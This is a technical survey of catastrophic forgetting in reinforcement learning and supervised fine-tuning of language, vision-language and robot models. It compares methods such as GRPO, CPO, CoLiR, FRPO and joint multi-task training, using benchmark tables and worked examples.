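In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce answers from a fixed set of examples. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared this method with reinforcement learning on the same prompts. They trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and a robot model with 7 billion parameters on picking up a can. They tested the language model on unrelated benchmarks of common sense, factual accuracy, instruction following and programming, and the robot model on opening and closing drawers. Models trained more gently forget less but also learn less, so they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between learning and forgetting that each method reached.

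As accuracy on the new task rose, scores on the old benchmarks barely changed with reinforcement learning but fell sharply with supervised training. The difference was largest in mathematics, where the model lost much of its earlier ability under supervised training even when it improved only slightly on the new task.

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested a longer sequence in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*. They trained a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters on seven question-answering tasks in turn, including science, geometry and pathology images. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Forgetting is the average drop from a task's best score, and MMLU-Pro is a general knowledge test that was not part of the sequence.

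| Training | Science questions, at the end | Average over seven tasks | Forgetting | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5 | 49.5 | – | 47.5 |
| Supervised, in sequence | 76.1 | 54.0 | 10.4 | 30.6 |
| Supervised, all tasks jointly | 95.2 | 62.9 | – | 33.2 |
| GRPO, in sequence | 93.0 | 60.0 | 2.3 | 48.3 |

GRPO came within three points of joint training without training on any data from earlier tasks. Joint supervised training also lost 14 points on MMLU-Pro, because mixing seven tasks protects performance only on those seven.

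The supervised runs in the table used a learning rate ten times as high, so part of the difference may come from larger steps. GRPO also learned less on one task, pathology images, where it finished at 41.3 per cent against 62.2 for supervised training. One reinforcement learning algorithm, ReMax, did not preserve general knowledge and lost 12 points on MMLU-Pro.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, trace reinforcement learning's advantage over supervised training in avoiding forgetting to on-policy data, meaning answers the model has just written during training. REINFORCE, which is much simpler than GRPO, resisted forgetting equally well. Supervised training on answers the model had written before training began still caused severe forgetting. Refreshing those answers during training, or training on answers from a reinforcement learning run, reduced the forgetting.

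Shenfeld and colleagues reached the same conclusion by separating two features of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that trains a model on its own answers and also makes its wrong answers less likely. A version that learned only from the model's own correct answers retained old skills about as well as GRPO. A method that made another model's wrong answers less likely forgot about as much as supervised training. Learning from mistakes therefore doesn't explain why GRPO forgets less than supervised training.

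### What the KL divergence explains

These studies seem to conflict on whether the KL divergence explains retention, partly because the term can mean either a penalty in the training objective or how far the model's behaviour actually moves, with or without a penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues used no penalty, and claim that reinforcement learning tends to find a solution close to the original model anyway.

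Suppose the model has to name an even digit. Before training, it answers 4 with probability 0.4, 2 with probability 0.1, and an odd digit otherwise. Reinforcement learning rewards both even digits equally, so the model can drop the odd ones and keep the rest in proportion, answering 4 with probability 0.8 and 2 with probability 0.2. The KL divergence from the old model, averaged over the new model's answers, is then log 2, or 0.69. If every supervised example gives the answer 2, the model learns to say 2 every time, and the divergence is log 10, or 2.3. Both trained models always answer correctly, but the supervised model's divergence is more than three times as large.

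Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, with right-or-wrong rewards and a suitably simple family of policies, policy gradient training ends at the always-correct policy closest to the starting point. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the contrast with supervised training by the source of the samples. Supervised training takes answers from a data set, so an answer the model would almost never give can change the model a lot. Such an answer almost never comes up in reinforcement learning, which samples answers from the model itself.

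To test the idea, they trained a small network to tell odd digits from even ones and measured how much it forgot about pictures of clothing. A curve based on the KL divergence on the digit task explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting across supervised training and reinforcement learning, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34 to 58 per cent. In the language models, the KL divergence explained 71 per cent. When the supervised labels were the correct ones closest to the model's existing behaviour, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

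Lai and colleagues tested the penalty separately by removing it. Average accuracy across their seven tasks fell only from 60.0 to 59.5 per cent, but training became unstable on the last three tasks and they had to restart it from earlier checkpoints. On a test of whether the model describes objects that are not in the picture, the score with step-by-step reasoning was 86.6 before training, 74.2 after training without the penalty, and 88.5 after training with it. The penalty therefore did little for accuracy on the tasks in the sequence but may have protected a skill outside it.

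Lai and colleagues suggest another reason for GRPO's stability. Supervised training always pushes the model towards the given answer, even if the model already gets the question right or has no chance of doing so. GRPO makes no update when all the answers in a group earn the same reward. This can also leave a skill unprotected, because a prompt the model always answers correctly has no influence on training until the model starts to fail on it. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026), language models gradually got worse at prompts they had mastered, even though the training set stayed the same and every prompt remained equally likely to come up. The models repeatedly learned and forgot some prompts, and replaying old ones reduced the forgetting.

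Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, offer evidence that the KL divergence does not fully explain forgetting. They identified the attention heads, small components that pass information between words, that a 3-billion-parameter model used to answer chemistry questions. Reinforcement learning preserved about 68 per cent of these heads and supervised training 52 per cent. The reinforcement learning model also retained more old skills, even though its outputs had moved further from the original model's. The study tested only one model on one task, and the researchers produced the reinforcement learning version by continuing to train the supervised one. They also measured the divergence on the old benchmarks, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues measured it on the new task, so the two results do not directly contradict each other.

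The theory also has a gap, because the bound on lost return applies to drift on old prompts, and low drift on new prompts does not guarantee low drift on old ones. Shenfeld and colleagues found that drift on the new task correlates strongly with lost performance on old tasks, but they do not know the mechanism, and they note that nobody has tested the relationship in the largest models.

### Forgetting on unfamiliar tasks

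Luo, Wang and colleagues suspected that earlier tests were too easy. The data sets that Lai and colleagues used came out two to seven years before the model, so its pretraining data may have included similar questions. Before the new training, the model answered 90.5 per cent of the science questions correctly. A model that needs to change little to learn a task will probably lose little of its other skills, and it may retain the task itself because its ability never depended on the new training.

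Their benchmark, MRCL, therefore uses five tasks published between May and October 2025, which the model learns in this order: questions from medical books, route finding, mathematics, visual puzzles and financial charts. They also checked that the model started with low accuracy and assigned low probability to the words of the correct answers.

The table shows their results, in per cent, for a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters. Each figure is an average over the five tasks.

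| Training in sequence | Just after each task | At the end | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 62.77 | 40.30 | 22.47 |
| GRPO | 59.34 | 48.46 | 10.88 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.67 | 52.15 | 6.52 |
| GSPO | 70.07 | 55.93 | 14.14 |
| CPO | 69.73 | 67.32 | 2.41 |

GSPO learned the tasks best, but by the end its scores had fallen by an average of about 14 points across the five tasks. No training followed the last task, so the average loss on the other four was about 17.7 points. Supervised training lost far more, which agrees with the earlier comparisons. The results refute the claim that reinforcement learning hardly forgets, but not the weaker claim that it forgets less than supervised training.

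The KL penalty appears to help in this table, but the gain did not hold across model sizes. Luo, Gao and colleagues later found leaked answers in the benchmark's data, corrected these and other errors, and reran every method. In the new runs, the penalty lowered GRPO's final accuracy by 2 points on a 2-billion-parameter model and 15 points on the 4-billion one, but raised it by 6 points on an 8-billion one. With the penalty, the 4-billion model's accuracy just after training on each task averaged only 37 per cent, compared with 62 per cent without it. This is probably because the penalty limits drift only on the new task's prompts.

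### Protecting the weights that moved most

Luo, Wang and colleagues propose CPO, a method related to EWC. Calculating EWC's importance values takes a lot of computation for a model with billions of weights, so CPO instead estimates a weight's importance from how far it moved during training. A weight with a strong influence on the model's answers tends to receive large updates, so a large movement suggests importance.

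The model learns its first task with ordinary GSPO. CPO then compares the weights before and after, picks out a fixed share of the weights in each matrix that moved furthest, and marks them as protected. During the second task, it adds a penalty to the training loss:

(λ / m) × Σ |θ_j − θ̃_j|,

where the sum covers the m protected weights, θ_j is a weight's current value and θ̃_j its value at the end of the previous task. After the second task, CPO adds the weights that moved furthest in that stage to the protected set, and so on. The method needs no old prompts and very little extra computation.

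Luo, Wang and colleagues show that a weight's expected squared movement is proportional to its Fisher importance times a factor that depends on the noise in the gradients and how the gradients align with the rewards. If this factor is similar for all weights, ranking them by movement gives the same order as ranking them by importance. A network may not meet this condition exactly, so they also tested each part of the method.

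| Training | At the end |
|---|---|
| GSPO | 55.93 |
| CPO, protecting random weights | 56.15 |
| CPO, with a squared penalty | 57.36 |
| CPO | 67.32 |

Protecting random weights barely helped, so the choice of weights matters. The shape of the penalty also matters. Suppose the new task pushes on a protected weight with a gradient of 0.01. A penalty of 0.02 times the absolute change pushes back with 0.02 as soon as the weight moves, so the weight stays put. A penalty equal to the squared change pushes back with only twice the change, so the weight drifts by 0.005 before the two balance. Luo, Wang and colleagues attribute the squared penalty's weaker result to such small changes adding up across many weights.

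CPO's gain over GSPO was uneven, with final accuracy 30.5 points higher on finding routes but 4.75 points lower on the puzzles. Its protected set starts empty, so it does not protect pretrained skills during the first task. In the original runs, CPO still finished above the untrained model on a set of outside benchmarks, with 64.3 per cent against 59.5. In the corrected runs, it finished slightly below the untrained model, with 54.9 against 57.3, but above GSPO, which scored 52.2.

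### Replaying a few old prompts

Luo, Gao and colleagues put the old tasks back into the objective because, by the performance difference lemma, a change in return on an old task depends on the current model's answers to that task's prompts. Their method, CoLiR, stores 80 prompts from each task and mixes them with new prompts in later training. The current model answers both, and the checkers score the answers. A batch of 32 prompts contains 4 old prompts during the second task and 8 from the third task onwards.

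At the end of a task, CoLiR keeps the 80 prompts on which training improved the model most. It considers only prompts to which the model now gives both right and wrong answers, and to which the model gave at least one wrong answer at the start. It measures improvement by averaging how much the log-probability of the correct answers the model wrote at the end rose during training and how much that of the wrong answers the model wrote at the start fell.

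Let p₀ and p₁ be the model's success rates on a prompt before and after training on the task. If training shifts probability from wrong answers to right ones without changing the relative probabilities of answers within each group, the score equals half the change in log[p/(1 − p)] as p goes from p₀ to p₁. A prompt that goes from 25 to 75 per cent success scores 1.10, and one that goes from 50 to 75 per cent scores 0.55. If the relative probabilities within the groups also change, the score is higher. CoLiR can compute the score from answers already generated during training, plus one extra round of probability calculations.

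The table gives accuracy in per cent on the corrected benchmark, just after each task and at the end. These figures are not comparable with the original CPO results.

| Training | 2 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSPO | 63.4 → 44.1 | 73.5 → 56.6 | 72.7 → 50.8 |
| CPO | 61.3 → 51.1 | 70.8 → 61.6 | 72.5 → 58.2 |
| CoLiR | 63.7 → 55.3 | 72.3 → 69.4 | 72.4 → 68.2 |

CoLiR had higher average accuracy than CPO at every model size, mostly because of one task. On the 8-billion-parameter model, it kept 94.8 per cent accuracy on finding routes, compared with 33.6 for CPO and 3.2 for GSPO. CoLiR scored slightly below CPO on each of the other four tasks, so a user who needed only those skills would prefer CPO. CoLiR also has to store old prompts.

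Most of CoLiR's improvement over GSPO comes from replay itself. On the 4-billion-parameter model, choosing 80 prompts at random from the eligible ones gave a final accuracy of 66.6 per cent, and choosing them by score raised this to 69.4 per cent. When CoLiR scored all prompts without first excluding any, accuracy fell to 60.8 per cent, probably because many prompts the model had mastered then got the highest scores. GSPO learns nothing from these prompts while the model keeps getting them right. CoLiR also adds a small KL penalty on the replayed prompts, and without it the final accuracy was 67.0 per cent.

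### Robot models that forgot little

Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, found almost no forgetting in vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements for a robot arm. They took a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned from robot demonstrations and trained it with GRPO on a sequence of simulated tasks, with no protection for old tasks.

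| Group of tasks | Success before | In sequence | Jointly | Forgetting, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial arrangement | 56.9 | 81.2 | 85.8 | 0.3 |
| Different objects | 55.6 | 93.2 | 95.7 | 1.0 |
| Long tasks | 83.0 | 89.8 | 90.5 | −2.4 |

Forgetting stayed below 2 points when the cameras, lighting, robot position or task order changed, and with two other models on two other simulators. A run of 30 tasks also showed little forgetting. Adding protection against forgetting mostly hindered learning. EWC, for example, finished at 66.1 per cent on the spatial tasks because its penalty slowed new learning and there was almost no forgetting to prevent.

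To find out why, Hu, Shim and colleagues changed one part of the training method at a time. The usual version uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the pretrained weights W₀ fixed and learns a small correction, so that each weight matrix becomes W₀ + BA. B and A are thin matrices, which restrict the correction to a few directions. The table gives results on the spatial tasks and success on other tasks that the model never trained on.

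| Recipe | Success at the end | Forgetting, in points | Success on untrained tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.2 | 0.3 | 57.1 |
| Supervised training instead of GRPO | 29.9 | 78.7 | 1.1 |
| Network with 12 million parameters | 13.1 | 11.4 | 0.0 |
| Training all weights, without LoRA | 7.3 | 40.9 | 0.0 |

Every change caused forgetting to return. The 11.4 points of forgetting in the small network understate the damage, because its success rate ended 53.7 points below where it had started. The network lost its pretrained skills, and it learned so little from the sequence that it had little to forget.

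They explain the benefit of a large network by the number of directions in which its weights can move. Let f_j be the importance of weight j for the pretrained skills, on a scale from 0 to 1, and g_j the new task's gradient for that weight. The average importance of the weights that the update would change is

E = Σ f_j g_j² / Σ g_j².

E was 0.02 for the large model and 0.16 for the small one. In the large model, the new task could mostly use weights that the old skills did not depend on.

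LoRA seems to work more by keeping changes to the weights small and even across layers than by restricting their direction. A much less restrictive version of LoRA changed the weight matrices in about as many directions on average as full training did, yet lost only 0.6 points to forgetting. By one measure, its changes were a tenth as large in total, and they varied much less between layers. With full training, a few layers changed drastically, and the old skills may have been lost there. However, a model that finishes at 7 per cent has collapsed on the new tasks too, so instability may also have contributed.

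### Skills outside the sequence

Testing a model only on the tasks in its training sequence can miss the loss of other skills. In *CFA*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models on a single MRCL task and then tested them on ten outside benchmarks. After GRPO training on the medical questions, the 2-billion-parameter model answered 99.8 per cent of them correctly, but its score on the worst-affected benchmark fell by 67.4 per cent. They found that object counting and document reading tended to collapse while science and reasoning improved, so the average over all ten benchmarks stayed roughly flat. The near-perfect medical score may be partly an artefact, since Luo, Gao and colleagues found leaked answers in the benchmark's data.

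To expose such losses, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues report the average change over the k worst benchmarks, for every k from one to ten. This is the worst single loss when k = 1 and the usual average when k = 10.

To reduce forgetting, content-free anchoring stores 1,280 sequences of 2,048 random tokens. Before training, the original model predicts the next token at each position in one pass over these sequences, and the method saves a summary of each prediction. During training, the current model processes a few of the same sequences, and the method penalises it if its predictions have changed. The penalty measures distance in the space where the model represents words, so replacing a word with a close synonym adds only a small penalty. An ordinary KL penalty would not distinguish the synonym from any other wrong word.

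Random text works as a reference, even though it is unrelated to counting or reading documents, because a change to the shared weights that damages those skills also tends to change how the model handles random text. Across three tasks and three model sizes, the worst loss with this method was between 0.1 and 9.1 per cent, while every rival method tested across the full set lost at least 36 per cent on some benchmark. Real examples worked better than random ones with only 320 sequences, but random ones worked better as the number grew. The theory also has a limit, since random text cannot protect a skill that is very close to the new task. Protecting such a skill requires examples of it.

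Refusing harmful requests is another skill that later training can erode. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train language models to refuse such requests while still answering harmless ones. They then trained the models on general instructions or school mathematics. The safety reward fell as the models' behaviour moved away from what it had been before this later training, and it fell less in larger models. Most of the later training was supervised, but further reinforcement learning for helpfulness also weakened safety.

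Their method, FRPO, prepares the model before the later training begins. It maximises the worst average reward that any policy within a given KL distance would earn. This amounts to replacing the average reward in GRPO with

−λ × log(average of e^(−r/λ)),

which gives low rewards extra weight. Take λ = 0.2, the value they used for safety. A policy that always earns 0.8 scores 0.8. A policy that earns 1 nine times in ten and 0 otherwise has a higher average, 0.9, but scores only 0.45. FRPO therefore prefers the consistent policy, which has no bad answers for later training to make more common.

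Models trained with FRPO kept more of their safety behaviour, and FRPO also helped preserve mathematical ability. Two versions of a model, one trained with GRPO and the other with FRPO, both scored 73.0 per cent on a mathematics test before they trained on programming. Afterwards, the GRPO version scored 42.3 per cent and the FRPO version 64.5 per cent, and they were equally good at programming. Unlike CPO and CoLiR, FRPO doesn't require whoever trains the model next to take precautions.

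### Why the studies disagree

How new the task is to the model accounts for much of the difference. Lai and colleagues used seven old tasks, and the robot model succeeded at more than half of its tasks before training. The 4-billion model averaged only about 35 per cent on MRCL before training. Two small experiments with the same images suggest the same explanation. Shenfeld and colleagues pretrained a small network on both clothing and digits, and it forgot slowly when reinforcement learning trained it further on digits. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues pretrained a similar network on clothing only, and its accuracy on clothing fell from 88.7 to 16.7 per cent when it then learned the digit task with GRPO. The set-ups may differ in other ways, but a network that already has some grasp of the new task probably needs to change less to master it.

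One robot result fits less well. On a simulator where the model started at about 19 per cent success, it also forgot almost nothing. But it gained only about 11 points, so this may be another case of little learning and little forgetting.

Pretraining gives a model skills that it can later lose, but it can also give the model room to learn new tasks without losing them, as the comparison with the 12-million-parameter robot network suggests. Beyond a certain size, extra parameters may not be enough to prevent forgetting. On the corrected MRCL, GSPO lost 22 points with the 8-billion-parameter model, 17 with the 4-billion one and 19 with the 2-billion one. The kind of input matters too, since Kumar, Zhang and colleagues found that text-only models forgot far less.

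The size of the update can affect forgetting more than the choice between supervised and reinforcement learning. On the corrected MRCL, supervised training with LoRA lost 9, 6 and 12 points at the three model sizes, less than GSPO did each time, although it learned less on the 4-billion-parameter model. Full supervised training lost between 18 and 21. Lai and colleagues trained all the weights with GRPO and their model forgot little, so LoRA isn't essential when the tasks are familiar and the learning rate is low. Training settings unrelated to the tasks, such as weight decay, also affect the size of the update. Weight decay steadily shrinks every weight, including those that only old skills need. Luo, Wang and colleagues used it, while Kumar, Zhang and colleagues found that their model retained slightly more without it.

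The studies that found little forgetting tend to combine familiar tasks, a large network and small updates, so the effects of these factors are hard to separate. Running GSPO with LoRA on MRCL would show whether small updates are enough to keep forgetting low when the tasks are new, and whether the model can still learn those tasks.

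## When training on all tasks together shares knowledge stably

Joint training needs no saved weights, stored prompts or drift penalties, because the agent keeps getting fresh experience from every task. Even so, the agent that learned eight Atari games together lost its ability at Seaquest while it was still practising the game. Other agents have learned dozens of tasks in one network and outperformed separate agents trained on one task each.

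### How tasks in one network help each other

Suppose the robot's drawer skill depends on one shared weight x, and its return on the drawer is −½x², which is highest at x = 0. Block practice pushes x upwards with a constant gradient of 0.1. If the drawer task has weight w in the average and the block task has 1 − w, then x moves in proportion to

−wx + (1 − w) × 0.1

and settles where this is zero, at x = 0.1 × (1 − w)/w. With equal weights, x stops at 0.1 and the drawer return falls by only 0.005. With w = 0.1, x stops at 0.9 and the loss is 0.405. With w = 0, as in sequential training, nothing pulls x back, and it rises for as long as block practice lasts.

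The drawer task pulls harder the further x moves, so joint training limits the damage without a reference policy. If the tasks are compatible, the block task's push also fades as the robot masters that task, and the drawer skill can recover completely.

Joint training also gives the shared layers more data. A robot that opens drawers, closes taps and pulls out plugs has to work out where its gripper is relative to the object in each task. If each of 25 tasks supplies 10,000 samples, the shared layers that compute this position learn from all 250,000, while each task's output head still learns from its own 10,000.

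### A bound on the average error

D'Eramo, Tateo and colleagues (2024) formalised this intuition as a theorem in *Sharing Knowledge in Multi-Task Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their network computes f_t(h(w_t(x))) for task t. The layers w_t convert the task's own inputs into a common format, all tasks share the layers h, and f_t converts the shared features into estimates of return. In each round of learning, the agent computes a target for every sample (the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, according to its current estimates) and fits the network to those targets.

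With T tasks and n samples per task, the average fitting error across tasks is, with high probability, at most about

a/√n + b/√(nT) + c/√n + ε*.

The constants a, b and c reflect how hard it is to learn w_t, h and f_t, and ε* is the smallest average error that any network of this form could reach. Of the three terms with these constants, only the one for the shared layers, h, shrinks as tasks are added. With n = 10,000 samples per task, it is 0.01b for one task and 0.002b for 25, the same as for one task with 250,000 samples. A further term, which accounts for the chance of an unlucky sample, also shrinks as 1/√(nT). Another theorem uses the errors from all the rounds to bound the average gap between the learned policies and the best ones.

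The proof assumes that the samples for each task are independent draws from a fixed distribution. An agent's own experience does not meet this condition, and D'Eramo and colleagues say that the bound applies to their deep reinforcement learning agents only if the samples are assumed to be independent, which is a simplification. The proof also assumes that every task supplies the same number of samples and that no part of the network can magnify a small change in its input without limit. The bound uses the worst discount factor and data coverage of any task, so it is loose unless the tasks are alike.

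The theorem bounds only the average error across tasks, which is its main limitation for the question of lost skills. Errors cannot be negative, so the error on one task can be as large as T times the average. The shared term in the bound falls as 1/√T, so the corresponding limit for any single task rises as √T. Adding tasks can therefore tighten the guarantee on average error while loosening it for each task.

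The term ε* is large if h is too small for all the tasks, but enlarging h makes f_t harder to learn. D'Eramo and colleagues expect a network sized for one task to be large enough for a moderate number of tasks.

Their experiments fit the theory. They made four versions of Car-On-Hill, a simple problem of driving a car up a slope, with different car masses and action strengths. One shared network came closer to the correct values than four separate networks, and its error fell further as they added versions. They then trained a shared agent on five control problems. It did better and more steadily than single-task agents on three of them, learned Car-On-Hill slightly more slowly, and performed about the same on the easiest.

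After training on the other four problems, the shared layers also gave a new agent a head start on Acrobot, a new task with a two-jointed pendulum. Freezing the layers helped early on, but the agent soon stopped improving. Freezing them for ten rounds of training and then letting them change worked best.

### Is joint training an upper bound?

Papers on sequential learning often treat the performance of joint training as the best a sequential agent could achieve. Caccia, Mueller and colleagues call it a "soft upper bound" in *Task-Agnostic Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

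An agent's average return across tasks cannot exceed that of the best policy its network can represent, whatever order it trains in. Joint training may fall well short of this limit, in which case a sequential agent with a better learning procedure can achieve a higher average return.

On Continual World, training on all tasks together did worse than some methods that learn the tasks in sequence. Wołczyk and colleagues trained one agent on the benchmark's ten robot-arm tasks at once, and it reached an average success rate of 51 per cent, or 65 per cent with PopArt, which rescales each task's returns. On the same ten tasks in sequence, EWC reached 66 per cent and PackNet 83 per cent. Later sequential methods reached 87 per cent on the twenty-task version.

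The joint agent probably had more trouble learning the tasks than keeping them. A sequential agent with no protection against forgetting succeeded about 84 per cent of the time on each of the ten tasks just after training on it, so the tasks could be learned one at a time within a million steps.

Wołczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons why joint training can be harder than sequential training. The first is that tasks with larger rewards can dominate joint training, whereas a sequential agent faces only one reward scale at a time. The gain from PopArt supports this. The second is that the critic has to estimate returns for ten tasks at once in joint training, but only for the current task in sequential training. They offer the critic explanation as a conjecture, although later experiments on critic size have made it more convincing.

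Two later changes make the 65 per cent figure a poor guide to how well joint training works now. Meta-World's newer reward functions keep returns in a similar range across tasks, and larger critics have improved joint training a good deal. The Continual World run was not repeated with either change, so we don't know how much of the 18-point gap to PackNet would remain.

Joint training has usually still performed better with large pretrained models, as it did for the vision-language model that learned 200 object classes and the robot model that learned spatial tasks.

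### A sequential agent that matched its joint version

Caccia and colleagues argue that PackNet's better result is hard to interpret. PackNet has no joint version, so comparing it with joint training changes the method as well as the order of the tasks. They instead trained each of several methods both on all tasks together and on the tasks in sequence.

Their own agent, 3RL, receives no task label. A recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, condenses the last 15 observations, actions and rewards into 30 numbers for the actor and critic. The agent also replays old experience. On its n-th task, a fraction (n − 1)/n of each training batch comes from earlier tasks, up to a limit of 80 per cent. Without that limit, only 5 per cent of each batch would come from the new task when the agent reached its twentieth.

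The main test used the first 20 Meta-World tasks, with 500,000 steps per task. 3RL's final performance matched that of its joint version and the other joint agents. Replay agents without the recurrent network performed well below their joint versions, even when they had task labels or a separate output head for each task.

The recurrent network lowered performance on single tasks by 8.2 per cent on average, so its advantage did not come simply from making the agent a better learner. Giving the other agents more parameters didn't close the gap, and combining the recurrent network with separate heads brought no improvement. Caccia and colleagues think the network relates a new task to familiar ones. For example, an arm that can pull a door open can reuse its grip on the handle when it has to push one shut, and change only what follows.

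They also found less gradient conflict in 3RL, measured as the variance of the gradients. This variance also rises when two gradients agree in direction but differ in size. Across agents, success had a correlation of −0.75 with conflict and −0.81 with instability in the critic's estimates. These correlations don't establish cause, because learning well may itself make the gradients steadier.

A more serious weakness of the result is that the joint agents were not very good, and a weak joint agent is much easier to match than a strong one. Separately trained models did better than every shared agent. Caccia and colleagues ran the ten Continual World tasks with Meta-World's newer, more complex version, and the sequential agents learned only four of them. The researchers had too little computing power to tune every method thoroughly, and they suspect that this led them to underestimate 3RL.

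By the end of the sequence, 3RL also closely resembles joint training, since four-fifths of every batch comes from old tasks. The remaining difference is that the data from those tasks is no longer fresh. The experiment shows that collecting data in sequence need not hurt performance much if the agent keeps its data and can work out which task it faces. It gives no reason to expect the same of an agent that discards its data.

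In a synthetic test of more than 80,000 runs, agents had to find the peak of a quadratic function, and 3RL outperformed its joint version when the problem had many dimensions. The scores were relative and came from the middle half of all runs, so they reflect performance with typical settings. Among the best-tuned tenth of runs, Caccia and colleagues saw no clear difference between sequential methods, so the recurrent network may mainly make training less sensitive to its settings.

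### Larger critics and more tasks

Researchers have proposed many specialised architectures for joint training, most of them larger than the plain networks they replaced. In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling*, McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) tested whether the designs or the extra parameters explained the improved performance. They widened an ordinary network with three hidden layers and a separate output head per task until it had about as many parameters as each of three specialised designs: Soft Modularization, PaCo and MOORE.

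The agents trained on the ten-task and fifty-task versions of Meta-World for two million steps per task, with ten runs of each set-up. Every update used the same number of samples from each task. The plain network matched or beat the specialised design of the same size.

Widening the network further brought more gains, though smaller each time. The widest network had 4,096 units per layer and roughly 34 million weights, compared with about 2 million weights at a width of 1,024 and 0.3 million at 400.

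They then changed the actor and the critic separately on the ten-task benchmark, starting from a width of 1,024 for both.

| Actor width | Critic width | Result against the starting point |
|---|---|---|
| 400 or 200 | 1,024 | About the same |
| 1,024 | 400 or 200 | Much worse |

A small actor could still represent the behaviour for all ten tasks, but the agent could not learn it with a small critic. This fits the conjecture about Continual World, where the joint agent's critic had only 256 units per layer. McLean and colleagues also attribute the difference to the number of value functions a joint critic must fit.

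More tasks also seemed to help large networks preserve plasticity. McLean and colleagues counted dormant neurons, units that respond so weakly to any input that they contribute almost nothing. With ten tasks, the share of dormant neurons rose with network size and was highest in the widest network. With fifty tasks, there were almost none at any size. Results on a 25-task set also suggested that large networks have less dormancy when they have more to learn. The researchers attribute this to ten tasks using only part of a large network, while fifty use all of it.

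The opposite happens in many sequential experiments, where each extra task leaves the network less able to learn the next. However, dormancy is only a proxy for the ability to learn. On ten tasks, the widest networks had the most dormant neurons and still had higher success rates, and nobody tested how well the trained agents could learn a new task. The fifty-task agents also trained for five times as many steps in total. Meta-World's tasks are short, closely related and rich in reward signals, so the pattern may not carry over to more varied sets.

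### Scaling to hundreds of tasks

Larger networks do not always help. Caccia and colleagues found no benefit from them on Meta-World. In *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical*, Nauman, Cygan and colleagues (2025) trained agents on 283 tasks from five benchmarks, including tasks with humanoid robots, a dexterous hand and Atari games. Plain critics got worse as they got larger, and SAC extended to many tasks without other changes performed worse on average than single-task agents.

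Their method, BRC, makes three changes. The critic is much larger, with normalisation layers and skip connections that keep the training of large networks stable. It predicts probabilities for a range of possible returns instead of a single number, which makes the size of its errors depend less on the size of the rewards. The agent also divides each task's rewards by the highest return it has seen on that task. Finally, the network receives a code for each task, which training adjusts along with everything else. Tasks whose robots had similar bodies ended up with similar codes.

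On nine humanoid tasks, Nauman and colleagues tried every combination of the three changes. Removing any one of them lowered performance, and the larger critic accounted for about 60 per cent of the total improvement. Performance rose steadily as this kind of critic grew, in both single-task and joint training, and the method scaled to a billion parameters. Gradient conflicts between tasks became rarer as the critic grew, and Nauman and colleagues suggest that methods such as PCGrad may be unnecessary beyond a certain size. Because the experiment varied size directly, it shows that a larger critic reduced conflict, but it doesn't establish how much of the performance gain came from that reduction.

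They also compared task codes with separate output heads. Agents with task codes did better at every network size, and agents with separate heads outperformed single-task agents only when the network was large enough.

On 20 harder tasks for a humanoid with dexterous hands, joint training with BRC needed half as much experience per task and about a fortieth as many updates as the best single-task agents. Pretraining on many tasks then made new ones faster to learn, and this advantage grew with model size and the number of tasks.

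In *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues (2026) used a wider variety of tasks, 200 in ten domains. Their agent, MR.Q, learns features by predicting the next internal state, the reward and whether the episode will end. It uses these predictions only to shape the shared features, not to plan. They compared it with Newt, a world-model agent that does plan, and gave both agents a written instruction for each task.

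MR.Q matched or beat Newt in all ten domains after 10 million steps. That result alone would have been weak evidence, because short runs favour agents that learn quickly and earlier tests of Newt used 100 million steps. But MR.Q also stayed ahead in longer runs of up to 50 million steps, and it did better on tasks neither agent had trained on.

The predictions explain only part of this advantage. When Obando-Ceron and colleagues removed feature learning altogether, the remaining agent did worse than MR.Q in three of four domains and equally well in the other. It still matched or beat Newt in all four, so some of Newt's deficit must come from something other than its features.

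Neither study reports forgetting, and average scores over so many tasks could easily hide the loss of a few skills.

### Three routes for language models

NVIDIA trained its language models Nemotron 3 Nano and Nemotron 3 Super on all their reinforcement learning environments together. It reports steady gains across the environments, whereas training on a single environment caused severe regressions in other abilities.

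Nemotron-Cascade trained on one domain at a time, starting with human preferences, followed by instruction following, mathematics, programming and software engineering. Its developers found that later stages rarely lowered scores on earlier domains and sometimes raised them.

For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA trained several specialist teachers and then distilled them into one model by training it to reproduce their behaviour. A similar method in robot learning trains separate teachers on different skills, then trains one student to copy them. This approach postpones the problem of sharing a network until the teachers have learned the skills, and the student then trains on all of them.

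These accounts don't settle whether joint or sequential training is better. Comparing training on one environment with training on all of them, using the same model, is close to a controlled test, but it shows only that training on a single environment does harm, not how a well-ordered sequence would have done. The scores from before and after each Nemotron-Cascade stage show whether that stage caused losses, but not whether a joint run would have ended higher. Comparing the model families is even less informative, because they differ in size, architecture and training data as well as in training order.

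The accounts may well be compatible. Nemotron-Cascade's stages overlap, since mathematics, programming and software engineering all reward long chains of correct reasoning, and its first stages are broad. Training on one narrow environment puts much less pressure on the model to preserve other skills. This explanation is consistent with the finding that models forget less on familiar tasks, but NVIDIA's comparisons do not isolate the effect of overlap or breadth.

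### The conditions that recur

Maximising average return does not sacrifice performance on any task when one policy is best at every task and every task has positive weight. Most conditions for stable joint training follow from this result.

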